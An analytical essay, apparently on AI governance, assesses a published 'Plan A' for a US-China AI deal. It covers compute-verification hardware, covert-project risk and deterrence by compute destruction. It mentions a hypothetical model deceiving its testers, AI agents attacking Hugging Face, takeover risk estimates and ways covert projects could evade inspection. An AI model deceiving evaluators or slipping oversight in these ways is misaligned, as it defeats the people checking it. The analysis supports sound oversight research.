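The parties would agree to one gap in the public record, since risky proposals would stay confidential until regulators decide on them. To be sure there are no other gaps, the parties would need inspectors to locate all the relevant chips and confirm that the monitored ones do only what their owners declare. Someone would also have to check that the published account of the research is complete and true.

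A regime can verify how a company used its chips and still miss a false account of what the company found. Suppose inspectors have counted every chip in a data centre and confirmed that the chips ran exactly the training runs the company declared. During one run the model started deceiving its testers, but the company's published summary calls the tests inconclusive. The monitoring devices would not detect this, because the chips did what the company said they would.

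Most research on verification is about chips. A RAND report co-written by Heim (2025), for instance, distinguishes checking that declared uses are accurate from checking that there are no undeclared uses or hidden data centres. Any deal to limit AI development needs both checks. Plan A depends more than most deals on an honest published account, because it relies on outsiders to spot what inspectors miss.

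### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to control. According to the UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. Under Plan A, the US and Chinese governments tell the few chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and post auditors in the factories. If a factory ships 100,000 chips in a month and the licensed data centres receive 99,000, the auditors know that 1,000 are missing and who handled them last.

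Existing chips would take more work to find. Most are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, which makes them hard to hide. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. This is how the group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, as Astral Codex Ten explains. Similarly, Kokotajlo tells Rodriguez in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies. At the optimistic end of the group's range, about 0.1 percent would escape monitoring.

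Smuggling is a reason to doubt these figures. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The central estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the computing power in China. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips. Because these ranges are so wide, nobody can be very sure what share of the chips a search would find.

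Epoch AI's central estimate already exceeds the 500,000 H100 equivalents in the scenario's covert project. But it is only a third of 1 percent of the 200 million projected in the scenario for 2029, so the authors' 98.5 percent could still be right. That figure would be wrong if smuggling kept pace with the growth in chips. If China had 15 percent of the world's chips in 2029 and could not account for a third of them, 5 percent of the world's chips, or about 10 million, would be missing.

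Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centres, where the Chinese government could find them if it wanted a deal. Kokotajlo argues that, for checking disclosure, it matters more that the Chinese government knows where China's chips are than that the US government does. If the Chinese government doesn't know, it can't prove its good faith, and the Americans will suspect a secret project. He would therefore either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

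Once the governments have found the chips, they move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Other proposals would introduce such controls more gradually. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes several ways to locate existing chips and phases in its rules. Gradual introduction would give inspectors time to correct their count, but a government that planned to cheat would also have longer to prepare.

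### Checking what the chips do

Auditors can't see what chips are computing, so they need monitoring devices. The simplest is a network tap, which copies the data on a cable without interrupting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a design with taps on every cable between a group of AI chips and the outside world. The taps compute a hash of the data, a short number that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor can later pick a hash and demand the original data, which goes to a secure facility for checking. If the operator hands over a different file, its hash won't match.

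The design does not require both governments to trust any one processor, which is useful because each would suspect hardware supplied by the other.

Taps at the data centre's boundary miss the data that chips inside exchange with each other. To capture it, inspectors need taps on the internal cables, which carry much more data. Cankaya estimates that internal taps would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data centre's total cost, and expects them to record random samples, at least at first.

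Inspectors can detect extensive cheating by rerunning a random sample of jobs and comparing the results with the originals. If they sampled 1 percent of all jobs and a company had hidden 500 undeclared jobs among the declared ones, they would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing them all. If the company had hidden only 20, that chance would be 82 percent. The method therefore works best against large training runs, which take many steps.

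Rerunning a job is a fair test only if the software gives exactly the same result each time, which ordinary AI software often doesn't. The company Thinking Machines reports that making its software repeatable reduces its performance by about 5 percent.

Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of the monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data centre. For a $50 billion campus, that share is $50 million to $500 million. Governments are unlikely to adopt or reject the plan because of its cost.

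It is less certain that the equipment would be ready in time. Scott Alexander says it would take one to two years, but he isn't neutral, since he has recommended grants to groups building it. Independent researchers are most confident about counting computing power. According to the UN brief, inspectors can verify its amount, location and allocation now or will be able to soon. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Equipment that two hostile governments would trust would be much harder to build.

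More complete systems are still at the design stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines taps with reruns on several kinds of trusted hardware. It adds a periodic wipe of the chips' memory so that nothing undeclared can remain there. In a first test by Amodo, a firm that works on such devices, wiping one rack of chips took about a day and apparently left more than 100 terabytes uncleared. The paper does not cover hidden data centres, which it describes as more a political problem than a technical one.

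Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* is more optimistic and reports that researchers are developing components and pilot systems, but the firm has an interest in the answer. Heim and his co-authors conclude that states could "eventually" verify compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) outlines workable approaches and argues that research done now would lower the cost and ease the security worries. Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Plan A mostly avoids those obstacles while AI runs in data centres, but would face them later, when robots fill its economy.

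### Checking the published account

Kokotajlo thinks public logs would expose violations faster than auditors could. If auditors visited once a month, a company could do what it liked between visits. Auditors who stayed on site might be too few, have only partial access, or lack the expertise to recognise what they saw. He gives the example of work that looks like harmless alignment research but in fact trains an AI to be superintelligent. If the logs appeared online in real time, rival companies and foreign governments would be looking at them too.

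They would see many of the logs only as summaries, though, and there would be far too many logs to read. Public logs make it possible to notice a violation quickly but don't guarantee that anyone will.

Technology can help detect false or altered records. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes hardware that would report how much computing a job used, what data it used and which training techniques it applied, in a form that outsiders could verify without seeing confidential details. Plan A could also publish a hash of every log entry as the computers wrote it. If a company later edited or deleted an entry, anyone who asked for the original would find out, because the company could not produce an entry that matched the hash.

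These methods can show that a record hasn't changed since the computer wrote it, but not that a researcher described her results fairly or wrote down a worry she mentioned to a colleague at lunch. Outsiders can test some descriptions by buying time on the campus and repeating the experiment, though only if they know the experiment took place. If their results are very different, the company either made a mistake or left something out.

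An employee may be the best source on omissions of that kind. The UN brief lists whistleblower protection as a verification method because staff can say whether their employer's claims are true. A whistleblower under Plan A could also point outsiders to the right file, which would help with the shortage of readers.

Publication also makes the inspectors' work easier. Much research on verification is about how to let a rival check a computation without learning trade secrets from it. If the code is already public, only the weights, the withheld data and customers' conversations need that protection.

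### What hidden chips could do

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The number of chips this assumes is unclear. If inspectors missed 1.5 percent of the world's 200 million chips, 3 million would be missing, but the covert project in the scenario has only 500,000. The figures agree if the project has 1.5 percent of China's chips and China has about a sixth of the world's. A project with all the chips that inspectors missed worldwide would be six times as large.

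The scenario's dates give a rough idea of how much this matters. With 1/200 of the world's research computing, the covert project takes about fifteen years to reach superintelligence, while an open race takes about one. That ratio is close to the square root of 200. The table applies the same square-root pattern to other cases as a simple illustration, and does not use the group's own, more detailed model.

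| Hidden chips (H100 equivalents) | Share of 2029 research computing | Time needed with the methods the authors assume | Time needed if methods are ten times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 32 years | 10 years |
| 500,000 | 0.5% | 14 years | 4.5 years |
| 3 million | 3% | 6 years | 1.8 years |
| 10 million | 10% | 3 years | 1 year |

The estimate of more than a decade is reasonable given its assumptions. It falls to about three years if inspectors lose track of 10 million chips, as in the smuggling example, and to less than five if the project has much better methods from the start. Some of those methods could come from the published research. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article defends the group's model by arguing that sudden improvements in AI design that work with little computing power have been rare. This defense assumes that they will stay rare, which inspectors can't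 enforce.

Better chips should help the covert project less than better methods, if the inspected factories supply only licensed customers. The project would have to use old hardware, and one commenter believes most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a fourteen-year project would run out of working chips long before it finished. But Alexander expects chips and methods to keep improving until university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. At that point, he says, no deal between countries that distrust each other would work, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers.

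A slow project also has to stay hidden for longer. If intelligence agencies had a 15 percent chance of finding it each year, it would have about a 10 percent chance of staying secret for fourteen years, but a 61 percent chance for three. One of the scenario's authors thinks someone would very likely detect a project of this size. He expects better technology, such as improved lie detectors, to make the world very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, but future lie detectors are of little use when the deal begins.

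Kokotajlo also argues that people who fear small hidden projects should fear today's race even more. If a tiny project could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could probably do it in a few months. This is a strong argument for preferring a deal to a race, but it doesn't show that the deal would be safe. Under the deal, the large projects would obey a capability ceiling that the hidden one ignores, so their greater speed would protect the world only if someone discovered the hidden project in time to respond.

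### Mutually assured compute destruction

If one side believes the other has broken the deal, its last resort is to move against the other's new data centres, which the plan puts within its reach. Kokotajlo also suggests building kill switches into new chips. American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. He recommends using both methods, partly in case the codes have a technical flaw.

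Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) earlier described a similar deterrent, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. Mowshowitz calls Plan A's arrangement a version of MAIM. The main difference is that under Plan A, both sides agree in advance to make their data centres easy to destroy.

The plan needs this penalty because the chips that accumulate under the deal would speed up any later race. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, how much danger that adds depends on how dangerous a race would have been anyway. If someone thinks a race would almost certainly cause human extinction, then making it a hundred times faster adds little risk in their view, but it could add a lot for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent because a shortage of computing power would keep progress slow.

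Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo about Tom Davidson's alternative, which is to let software improve while limiting the growth in chips. Kokotajlo called it very reasonable. It would leave governments with less to destroy if the deal failed, but covert projects could copy more while the deal lasted.

A critic raised a more basic problem in an exchange with the AI Futures Project. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch and each side knows the other can see it. A dangerous advance in AI gives no such signal. The critic compared finding out about one to learning of a nuclear attack from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing.

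Suppose American leaders think losing their own new data centres would be a fifth as bad as a Chinese superintelligence. They should then destroy China's data centres only if they think a Chinese superintelligence is more than 20 percent likely. If American experts put the chance at 40 percent and Chinese experts put it at 5 percent, Beijing would see an American strike as unprovoked. The threat to strike also becomes less credible as the economy comes to depend on AI. Once losing the data centres is half as bad as a Chinese superintelligence, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

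Kokotajlo accepts much of this. His team worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous, and he thinks every plan for building superintelligence carries that risk. He expects Plan A's slower pace and public research to reduce the risk, and he recommends Plan S to anyone who considers the reduction insufficient.

Kokotajlo also accepts that governments might not carry out the threat. A new American president might start building superintelligence because researchers had made real progress on alignment. Other countries might have doubts but hope for the best, because they weren't frightened enough to wreck their own economies. He thinks this would still be much better than today's situation, because the world would have had several more years to write and criticise safety cases.

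The same critic worries that a government could use the threat for unrelated ends. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by destroying both countries' chips. Or an unstable American president might trigger the destruction on impulse. Kokotajlo says the damage should be severe enough that nobody would do this over something like a tariff. Such damage deters a government only if its leaders weigh the consequences calmly and don't expect to lose much less than their rival. Kill switches would make the destruction less bloody, as he intends, but they might also make a reckless leader more willing to trigger it.

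The penalty also suits some violations better than others. It could stop a government that openly trained a forbidden model in a declared data centre. It would be much weaker against a covert project, because the hidden chips would survive. No government would wreck its own economy because a foreign company left an embarrassing test out of its logs. Gaps in the public record would need smaller penalties, such as fines from the company's own regulator or the tariffs and trade controls that Kokotajlo mentions for lesser disputes.

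### What arms control suggests

Arms-control agreements show how inspection works between governments that don't trust each other. Astral Codex Ten uses START, New START and the Iran nuclear deal to argue that such agreements don't last.

| Agreement | What inspectors counted | Period | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| START | Missiles, launchers and bombers, with a set number of warheads assumed for each type | 1994–2009 | It expired, and New START took effect 14 months later |
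| New START | Missiles, launchers and bombers, and the actual warheads on selected missiles | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Centrifuges and enriched uranium | 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew |

Missiles are large and sit in known places, so START let inspectors count them and assumed that each type carried a fixed number of warheads. New START went further and let inspectors count the warheads on a chosen missile. Neither treaty limited the warheads that each side kept in storage. Plan A is more ambitious because it aims to account for nearly every chip, including those in ordinary commercial use.

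The Iran deal resembles Plan A's control of chip factories. Inspectors monitored uranium from the mine onwards and watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so Iran would have had to build a whole secret supply chain to cheat. Verification worked, and the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The agreement still failed, because the United States left in May 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

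START also contained a small precedent for publishing research. It required each country to share the data its missiles transmitted during test flights and, with a few exceptions, banned encrypting that data. The other country could record the same signals and check the shared data against them. New START required sharing for only a limited number of launches a year. The rule covered a narrow set of measurements, and much of what Plan A would publish has no independent signal to check it against.

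The analogy is weakest where software is involved. A missile is still a missile the day after inspectors count it, but a chip can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model within minutes. AI inspectors therefore have to count chips and continuously monitor how they are used. But they have the advantage of factory records, which show roughly how many chips exist.

The treaties' lifespans matter too, since Plan A has to last about a decade. START and New START each lasted fifteen years. A deal that began in 2030 and lasted as long would run until 2045, past the planned handover to aligned AIs. The Iran deal lasted about two years and four months before the United States withdrew. A Consortium that broke up that quickly would end in 2032, three years before the long pause for alignment research is due to begin.

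## Whether companies, Washington and Beijing would agree

The end of the Iran deal shows that good verification is not enough to make a government want an agreement. Plan A needs two governments to want one at the same time. It also needs AI companies either to accept the loss of their trade secrets or to fail in Congress and the courts if they fight to keep them.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* says that the leading AI companies and many parts of the US executive branch will probably oppose total research transparency. The companies would dislike helping competitors catch up, and governments rarely give a geopolitical rival information it could use against them.

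### What companies would lose

Investors pay for the profits they expect, and some of those profits come from methods that rivals don't have. If investors value a company at $500 billion and attribute a fifth of that to its secret methods, publishing them would cost shareholders, including employees who hold shares, about $100 billion. The Planned Obsolescence essay favors total research transparency, but says it would mean "strong-arming the world's most powerful companies" into wiping out extremely valuable intellectual property.

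Some companies would lose much less than others, and those with weaker methods might gain. The company with the best methods would have the most to lose and the most money to spend on lobbying.

Kokotajlo's case to the leading companies is partly about power. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argues that even a chief executive who hopes to control a superintelligence should worry that someone else, such as the president or a rival, will end up controlling it. He admits that chief executives and presidents are the hardest people to persuade, because they might be tempted to race. A company's board would probably find the argument weak, since publication would cost shareholders money immediately and the power struggle might never happen.

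There is better evidence that companies would accept a slowdown than that they would agree to publish their research. After the scenario came out, about 1,000 AI company employees signed a petition calling for the government to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it, which he found very encouraging. But a company could sincerely support a slowdown and still fight publication, because a slowdown that binds everyone lets each company keep its secrets and its place in the market.

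A leading company that expected the government to block its models might agree to publish its research in return for predictable rules, especially if its rivals had to publish too. Kokotajlo says the Trump administration went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to using export controls to stop the deployment of a Claude model, because officials feared that users could get around its safeguards.

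### What American law would allow

If the companies refused, Congress could try to compel them. The main precedent on trade secrets is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency safety data before it could sell pesticides. A 1978 law let the agency publish much of this data and use it when assessing rivals' products. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes, can protect trade secrets.

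Monsanto's claim depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data from those years could require compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because it knew then that the agency might publish it.

Plan A's timetable fits this rule fairly well. If training stops in 2029 and restarts in 2030 only under permits that require publication, a company will know the terms when it applies. Methods it invented earlier are a harder case, because it paid for them when it could expect to keep them secret. If a court valued the older secrets of five companies at $100 billion each, the government would owe $500 billion.

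A more recent case, *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), could help the companies. It concerned a programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop. The government cited *Monsanto* to argue that growers accepted this condition by choosing to sell raisins. The Court disagreed. It held that the government may attach conditions to permission to sell dangerous pesticides, but that selling ordinary produce is different. AI companies would say that training a model is more like selling raisins. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the government would have a good argument that it is more like selling pesticides.

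Under *Monsanto*, a company may win compensation for a disclosure but usually cannot stop it. It would have a better chance of stopping it under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Since *Zauderer* (1985), courts have been more willing to allow rules that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. A loss curve is factual, but a court might doubt that research records are the kind of commercial information *Zauderer* covers.

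Requiring companies to publish their judgements would be legally riskier. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A rule requiring an AI company to publish its opinion of how dangerous its model is could face the same objection. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, so companies could also challenge an order to publish their training code.

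Export controls would cause fewer problems for full publication than for limited sharing. American rules restrict the release of some non-public technology to Chinese citizens, even inside the United States. With narrow exceptions, they don't cover published information. A company could therefore be allowed to post a training method online but need a licence to show it privately to a Chinese auditor.

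Plan A would still need licences or new rules, because Chinese auditors would see hardware and security arrangements that stay secret. The executive branch can make most of these changes itself, so export controls would be a minor obstacle for a president who wanted the deal. The constitutional claims would remain, and a court order that suspended publication for a year or two would leave China unsure whether the United States could keep its commitments.

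### What Washington would give up

Kokotajlo says the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, which he calls "a serious concession to China", but keep its lead in computing power. In return for the concession, the scenario's deal guarantees the United States some advantage in computing. He has no strong view on the exact terms, and suggests that Americans who find the deal too generous ask for more.

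The Planned Obsolescence essay predicts that the American lead in computing would shrink too, because Plan A regulates competition over chips. Even if the United States kept three times as many chips as China, they would give it less of an advantage under the deal. It could use the extra chips to serve more customers, but not to train a model above the capability ceiling.

The concession may be smaller than it looks, because Kokotajlo also assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American AI companies and gets their methods "for free, basically". If so, the United States has already lost most of what it would give up by publishing. But China would also gain little from publication, and would have less reason to accept inspectors in exchange. If American secrets were more secure, China would have more reason to bargain for them, but the United States would lose more by giving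 them up.

Kokotajlo gives American officials three reasons to want the deal, and thinks any one of them could be enough. The first is the risk of losing control of AI. The second is that a president or chief executive with sole control of superintelligence could end American democracy, which should worry anyone who wants the United States to beat China for democracy's sake. The third is the risk of war, since other countries might attack rather than wait for an American company to make their armies obsolete.

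These are good reasons for the country, but a president would have to act on them. Only people who already take loss of control seriously would find the first persuasive, and acting on the second would mean giving up a possible source of enormous personal power. The 2025 AI Action Plan took a different view of American interests. ITPro's *Does the US AI Action Plan add up* quotes the plan, whose authors included Secretary of State Marco Rubio, as stating that it is "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

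### What Beijing would gain and accept

China would get American methods, time to catch up, and a guarantee that the United States would not reach superintelligence first. In return, it would have to let American inspectors into its data centres, build new ones where the United States could easily seize them, and publish its own research. Its companies would also have to stop releasing advanced open-weight models, which have won them users around the world.

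The authors mainly argue that the side that is behind has more reason to want a deal. If the United States reached superintelligence even six months before China, those months could be decisive. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders currently probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. As long as this is so, he expects them to refuse a deal. He hopes that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face will change their minds about the danger, or that they will realise they are not going to catch up in time.

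A critic, in an exchange with the AI Futures Project, doubts that China will come to see itself as losing. He puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and points out that China leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else. He is unsure whether the American lead will last, whether it would be decisive if it did, and whether Chinese leaders would recognise this in time. If each had a 60 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only about 22 percent. He thinks a rising and confident country is unlikely to accept one of the most invasive deals in history on those grounds.

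The group replied that its argument about China would be much weaker if China caught up or failed to see that a few months could matter, but that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. The critic accepted this.

He also expects the lack of rules for settling disputes to deter both governments from signing. A leader in Beijing who signed would be giving Washington a definite ability to cripple China's economy in order to avoid a vague danger that some AI might one day take over. The leader would first want to know how the two countries would settle a disagreement over, say, a new training method. A vote among Consortium members wouldn't reassure Beijing if democracies could outvote it.

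China could also keep copying American methods, build up its own chip industry, and see whether the American lead lasts. Another critic of the plan complains that it treats a negotiated settlement as the natural outcome, when negotiation is only one of many tools available to China.

Being behind can also make a country less willing to accept inspection. China has long refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. A weaker power may want to hide how weak it is, and if China disclosed where its data centres were and the deal then failed, the United States would know which sites to attack.

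China's public position is friendlier to openness, at least in general terms. PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* reports that Premier Li Qiang complained in 2025 that monopolies and restrictions could make AI "an exclusive game for a few countries and companies". It also reports that China wants countries to coordinate on risk testing, incident response and transparency. Publishing American algorithms would fit Li's complaint well, but it is much less clear that China's idea of transparency includes American inspectors in Chinese data centres.

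### Why the deal might not be public

Even if both governments wanted to see each other's research, they might not want anyone else to see it. One reader of the exchange with the AI Futures Project asked why China would agree to Plan A rather than a version without its privacy protections, since the people in charge could agree to leave everyone else with less power. The same question applies to publication, because American and Chinese inspectors could check compliance without letting a company in India or a student in Brazil read the research.

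China's government would have a particular reason to object to publication. Its rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so complete training records would show Chinese citizens which answers companies had trained their models to avoid. American officials might also want to keep some information secret, such as how a company had adapted a model for the military.

Filtered transparency would suit both governments better than total research transparency, and would burden the companies less. One of the scenario's authors has said that total research transparency is harder to achieve and that Plan A does not depend on it. The Planned Obsolescence essay also concludes that the world will most likely have to settle for something more limited, built on outside auditors. But a deal that only the two governments could check would lose much of the benefit the scenario's authors want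 from public scrutiny. Total research transparency would survive the negotiations only if a group with influence over at least one of the governments, such as Congress, voters or allied countries that supply parts for chips, insisted on it.

### When both governments would sign

If being behind makes a government want a deal, whatever makes one government keener tends to make the other less keen. Kokotajlo said the United States was probably less likely than China to want a deal, though he wasn't sure. Americans may take loss of control more seriously, but their lead makes it easier for them to believe that everything is fine.

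A calculation shows how worried about catastrophe a government would have to be to prefer the deal to racing. Suppose it values winning the race at 100, an enforced tie at 50, and either losing or a catastrophe at 0. With Kokotajlo's 15 percent risk of catastrophe under Plan A, the deal is worth 42.5. The value of racing depends on how likely the government thinks a catastrophe is, and on its chance of winning if there isn't one.

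| Government's estimate of its chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe in a race above which it prefers the deal |
|---|---|
| 40% | Prefers the deal at any risk |
| 50% | 15% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 80% | 47% |
| 90% | 53% |

If both governments gave the United States an 80 percent chance of winning the race, China would sign an agreement no matter how risky it thought racing was. Washington would sign only if it put the risk of catastrophe in a race above 47 percent. Lifland estimates a 75 percent chance of AI takeover if the race continues, which is far above that threshold, but a president who put the risk at 10 percent would keep racing. If Washington gave itself an 80 percent chance of winning and Beijing gave itself 60 percent, each would sign only if it was seriously worried about AI itself.

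Concessions help one side at the other's expense. Suppose guaranteed extra computing made the deal worth 60 to the United States and 40 to China, before allowing for the risk of catastrophe. Washington's threshold would fall from 47 to 36 percent, while China's, assuming it gave itself a 60 percent chance of winning, would rise from 29 to 43 percent. The calculation leaves out the danger of war during a race, which would lower every threshold.

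Evidence that AI is dangerous is more useful, because it makes both governments want a deal more at the same time. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games, in which people play governments and companies as AI advances. In quite a few of them, the United States and China agreed to a drastic shutdown, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue. Kokotajlo takes this as a sign that governments can change course very quickly, and points out that an alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union also seemed impossible until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. But for Plan A to work, governments would have to change course before such a disaster.

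Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors put the odds of Plan A "or something like it" happening at 5 to 20 percent. In August, Lawfare's interviewer said that Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent after the attack on Hugging Face and lowered his estimate for Plan D, the race, from 30 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo did not dispute these figures.

The chance of total research transparency must be lower than 18 percent, because "something like" Plan A could include a deal with much less disclosure. If half of such deals required full publication, the chance would be 9 percent.

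### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo now has doubts about the order of events in the scenario, where little of importance happens until the United States makes a deal with China. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher and former OpenAI employee, criticised this order because it assumes, as Washington does, that America can't regulate AI unless China does the same. Many Americans already want strict regulation whatever China does.

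Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he was sympathetic to the criticism. He wondered whether the scenario should have had the United States regulate its own companies first, see what China did, and propose a deal if China raced ahead recklessly. He thought this might be more realistic and closer to what the group would actually recommend. Rodriguez and Cox's summary makes this sound more settled, with the United States regulating first and then inviting China to match it. Kokotajlo was also cautious with Lawfare, calling the scenario's order of events "one of the possible regrets" and saying that a deal would be more likely if the United States already had a good version of the rules at home.

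As a possible first step, he suggested making companies spend 80 percent of their computing on customers and 20 percent on research and training, which he thinks now use about half. He guessed that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. His rule of thumb, that research goes about three times slower with a tenth of the computing, implies that this cut would slow research by about 35 percent.

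He expects China to gain little ground, because so much Chinese progress comes from copying American companies. If American companies made fewer discoveries, Chinese companies would have less to copy. His prediction depends on Chinese companies continuing to follow American ones. A Chinese company that was close behind and had good ideas of its own could take the lead.

Regulating American companies before reaching a deal with China makes sense for a slowdown, because the United States could lift a limit on research computing if China refused to join. It makes much less sense for publication, because China would get the plan's main concession without admitting inspectors, and the United States could not take the published algorithms back. Washington could start with measures that reveal less, such as requiring companies to report more to regulators, and hold back full publication as an offer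 in the negotiations.

### The talks of September 2026

The United States and China have at least agreed to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its statement the next day, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term "super intelligence", but the different names suggest that the two governments may not yet agree on what they are discussing.

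The announced measures cover incidents and further talks, but not the publication of research. An incident channel could lead to some disclosure between the governments. If an American company's AI agents attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing would want to know how it had happened and would probably ask for the company's logs. But Washington could provide a short summary and keep the logs secret.

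Neither government has committed to slowing down as part of the dialogue. On 29 September, four days after the announcement, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The next exchange is due by November.

Kokotajlo compares the cooperation he envisions to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which hundreds of officials were in constant contact while the two sides still distrusted each other. Regular talks about incidents could grow into something similar, although the wartime allies had already agreed on a common enemy.

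## The government capacity the plan assumes

If those talks did lead to a deal, the two governments would have to run it for a decade or more. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* treats bad decisions by governments and companies during those years as a bigger worry than covert projects, and it expects publication to improve those decisions. That works only if governments can understand what companies disclose, decide well, act in time, and resist abusing the access the deal gives them.

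| What governments have to do | In the dispute over continual learning | Elsewhere in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Understand what companies disclose | See that the method would undermine existing safety cases | Judge which capabilities are too dangerous to develop yet |
| Decide well | Agree on a ban | Judge when AIs are trustworthy enough for the handover |
| Act in time | Ban the method before companies build products on it | Make the offer to China about a year before superintelligence would arrive |
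| Resist abusing their access | Avoid using safety as a pretext to hold back a rival's company | Leave customers' conversations alone |

### The continual-learning dispute

The 2031 dispute over continual learning begins with only some interesting early results. American regulators and independent risk assessors want a ban, Chinese regulators see no need for one, and the two presidents settle the matter by phone. Although the story was written to recommend disclosure, its regulators disagree even when they have the same public evidence.

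Once the presidents have agreed on a ban, the scenario leaves the details and most of the technical work to each country's regulators. A company could let its model acquire skills after release by having it adjust its own weights every night, using what happened that day, or by letting it keep a growing file of notes to read before each task. A ban on changing the weights would not cover the notes, while a ban on all learning after release would outlaw an assistant that remembers a customer's preferences. Regulators in both countries would have to ban the same methods, and then recognise those methods in code they didn't write.

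Washington also has a selfish reason to object, because the discovery belongs to a Chinese company. Publication helps because researchers in other countries could judge whether Washington was sincere in objecting on safety grounds. But the presidents could still strike a bargain that had little to do with safety, such as a ban in return for a tariff cut.

### A deal without a decision procedure

Planned Obsolescence describes total research transparency as the regime's main mechanism for deciding on regulation. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that publication only reveals facts, and that once everyone knows about a training method, the outcome depends on power. In the scenario, countries ban practices that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

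The critic says governments usually sign agreements to narrow what they will have to fight over later. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, aims to produce different results from a contest of strength. Plan A describes in detail how regulators would bind companies and how each government could cripple the other's computing. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", since it has almost nothing on how the governments would settle a disagreement before resorting to this.

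He doubts the gap would be easy to fill. A procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. An institution run by governments might also have incentives as bad as those of competing AI companies, and nobody can check until someone describes the institution.

The authors would welcome a better design, but maintain that even their loose structure would improve on the present.

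The WTO's history partly supports them. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which could no longer hear new appeals after December 2019. Even a detailed procedure therefore needs the continued support of the strongest members. But the system had worked for more than twenty years by then, longer than Plan A needs.

Both governments might accept a simple default rule because it would treat them alike. Suppose each government, judging independently, objects to 70 percent of dangerous methods and mistakenly objects to 20 percent of safe ones.

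| Rule | Dangerous methods banned | Safe methods banned |
|---|---|---|
| Either government can impose a ban | 91% | 36% |
| Both governments must agree to a ban | 49% | 4% |

Plan A treats losing a method as much less harmful than allowing a dangerous one, so the first rule suits its priorities. Under that rule, the Americans could have stopped continual learning without consulting the other government. Either government could also block every method in which the other's companies were ahead. Having bans lapse after six months unless independent reviewers supported them would limit this, but the two governments would have to agree on the reviewers.

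### Selective optimism

The scenario avoids some of these problems by assuming that America chooses wisely, so in the continual-learning dispute the Chinese regulators are the ones who are too relaxed. The story would be harder to tell if an American company had made the discovery. American regulators might have approved it because it was worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and Beijing would have had to talk them out of it.

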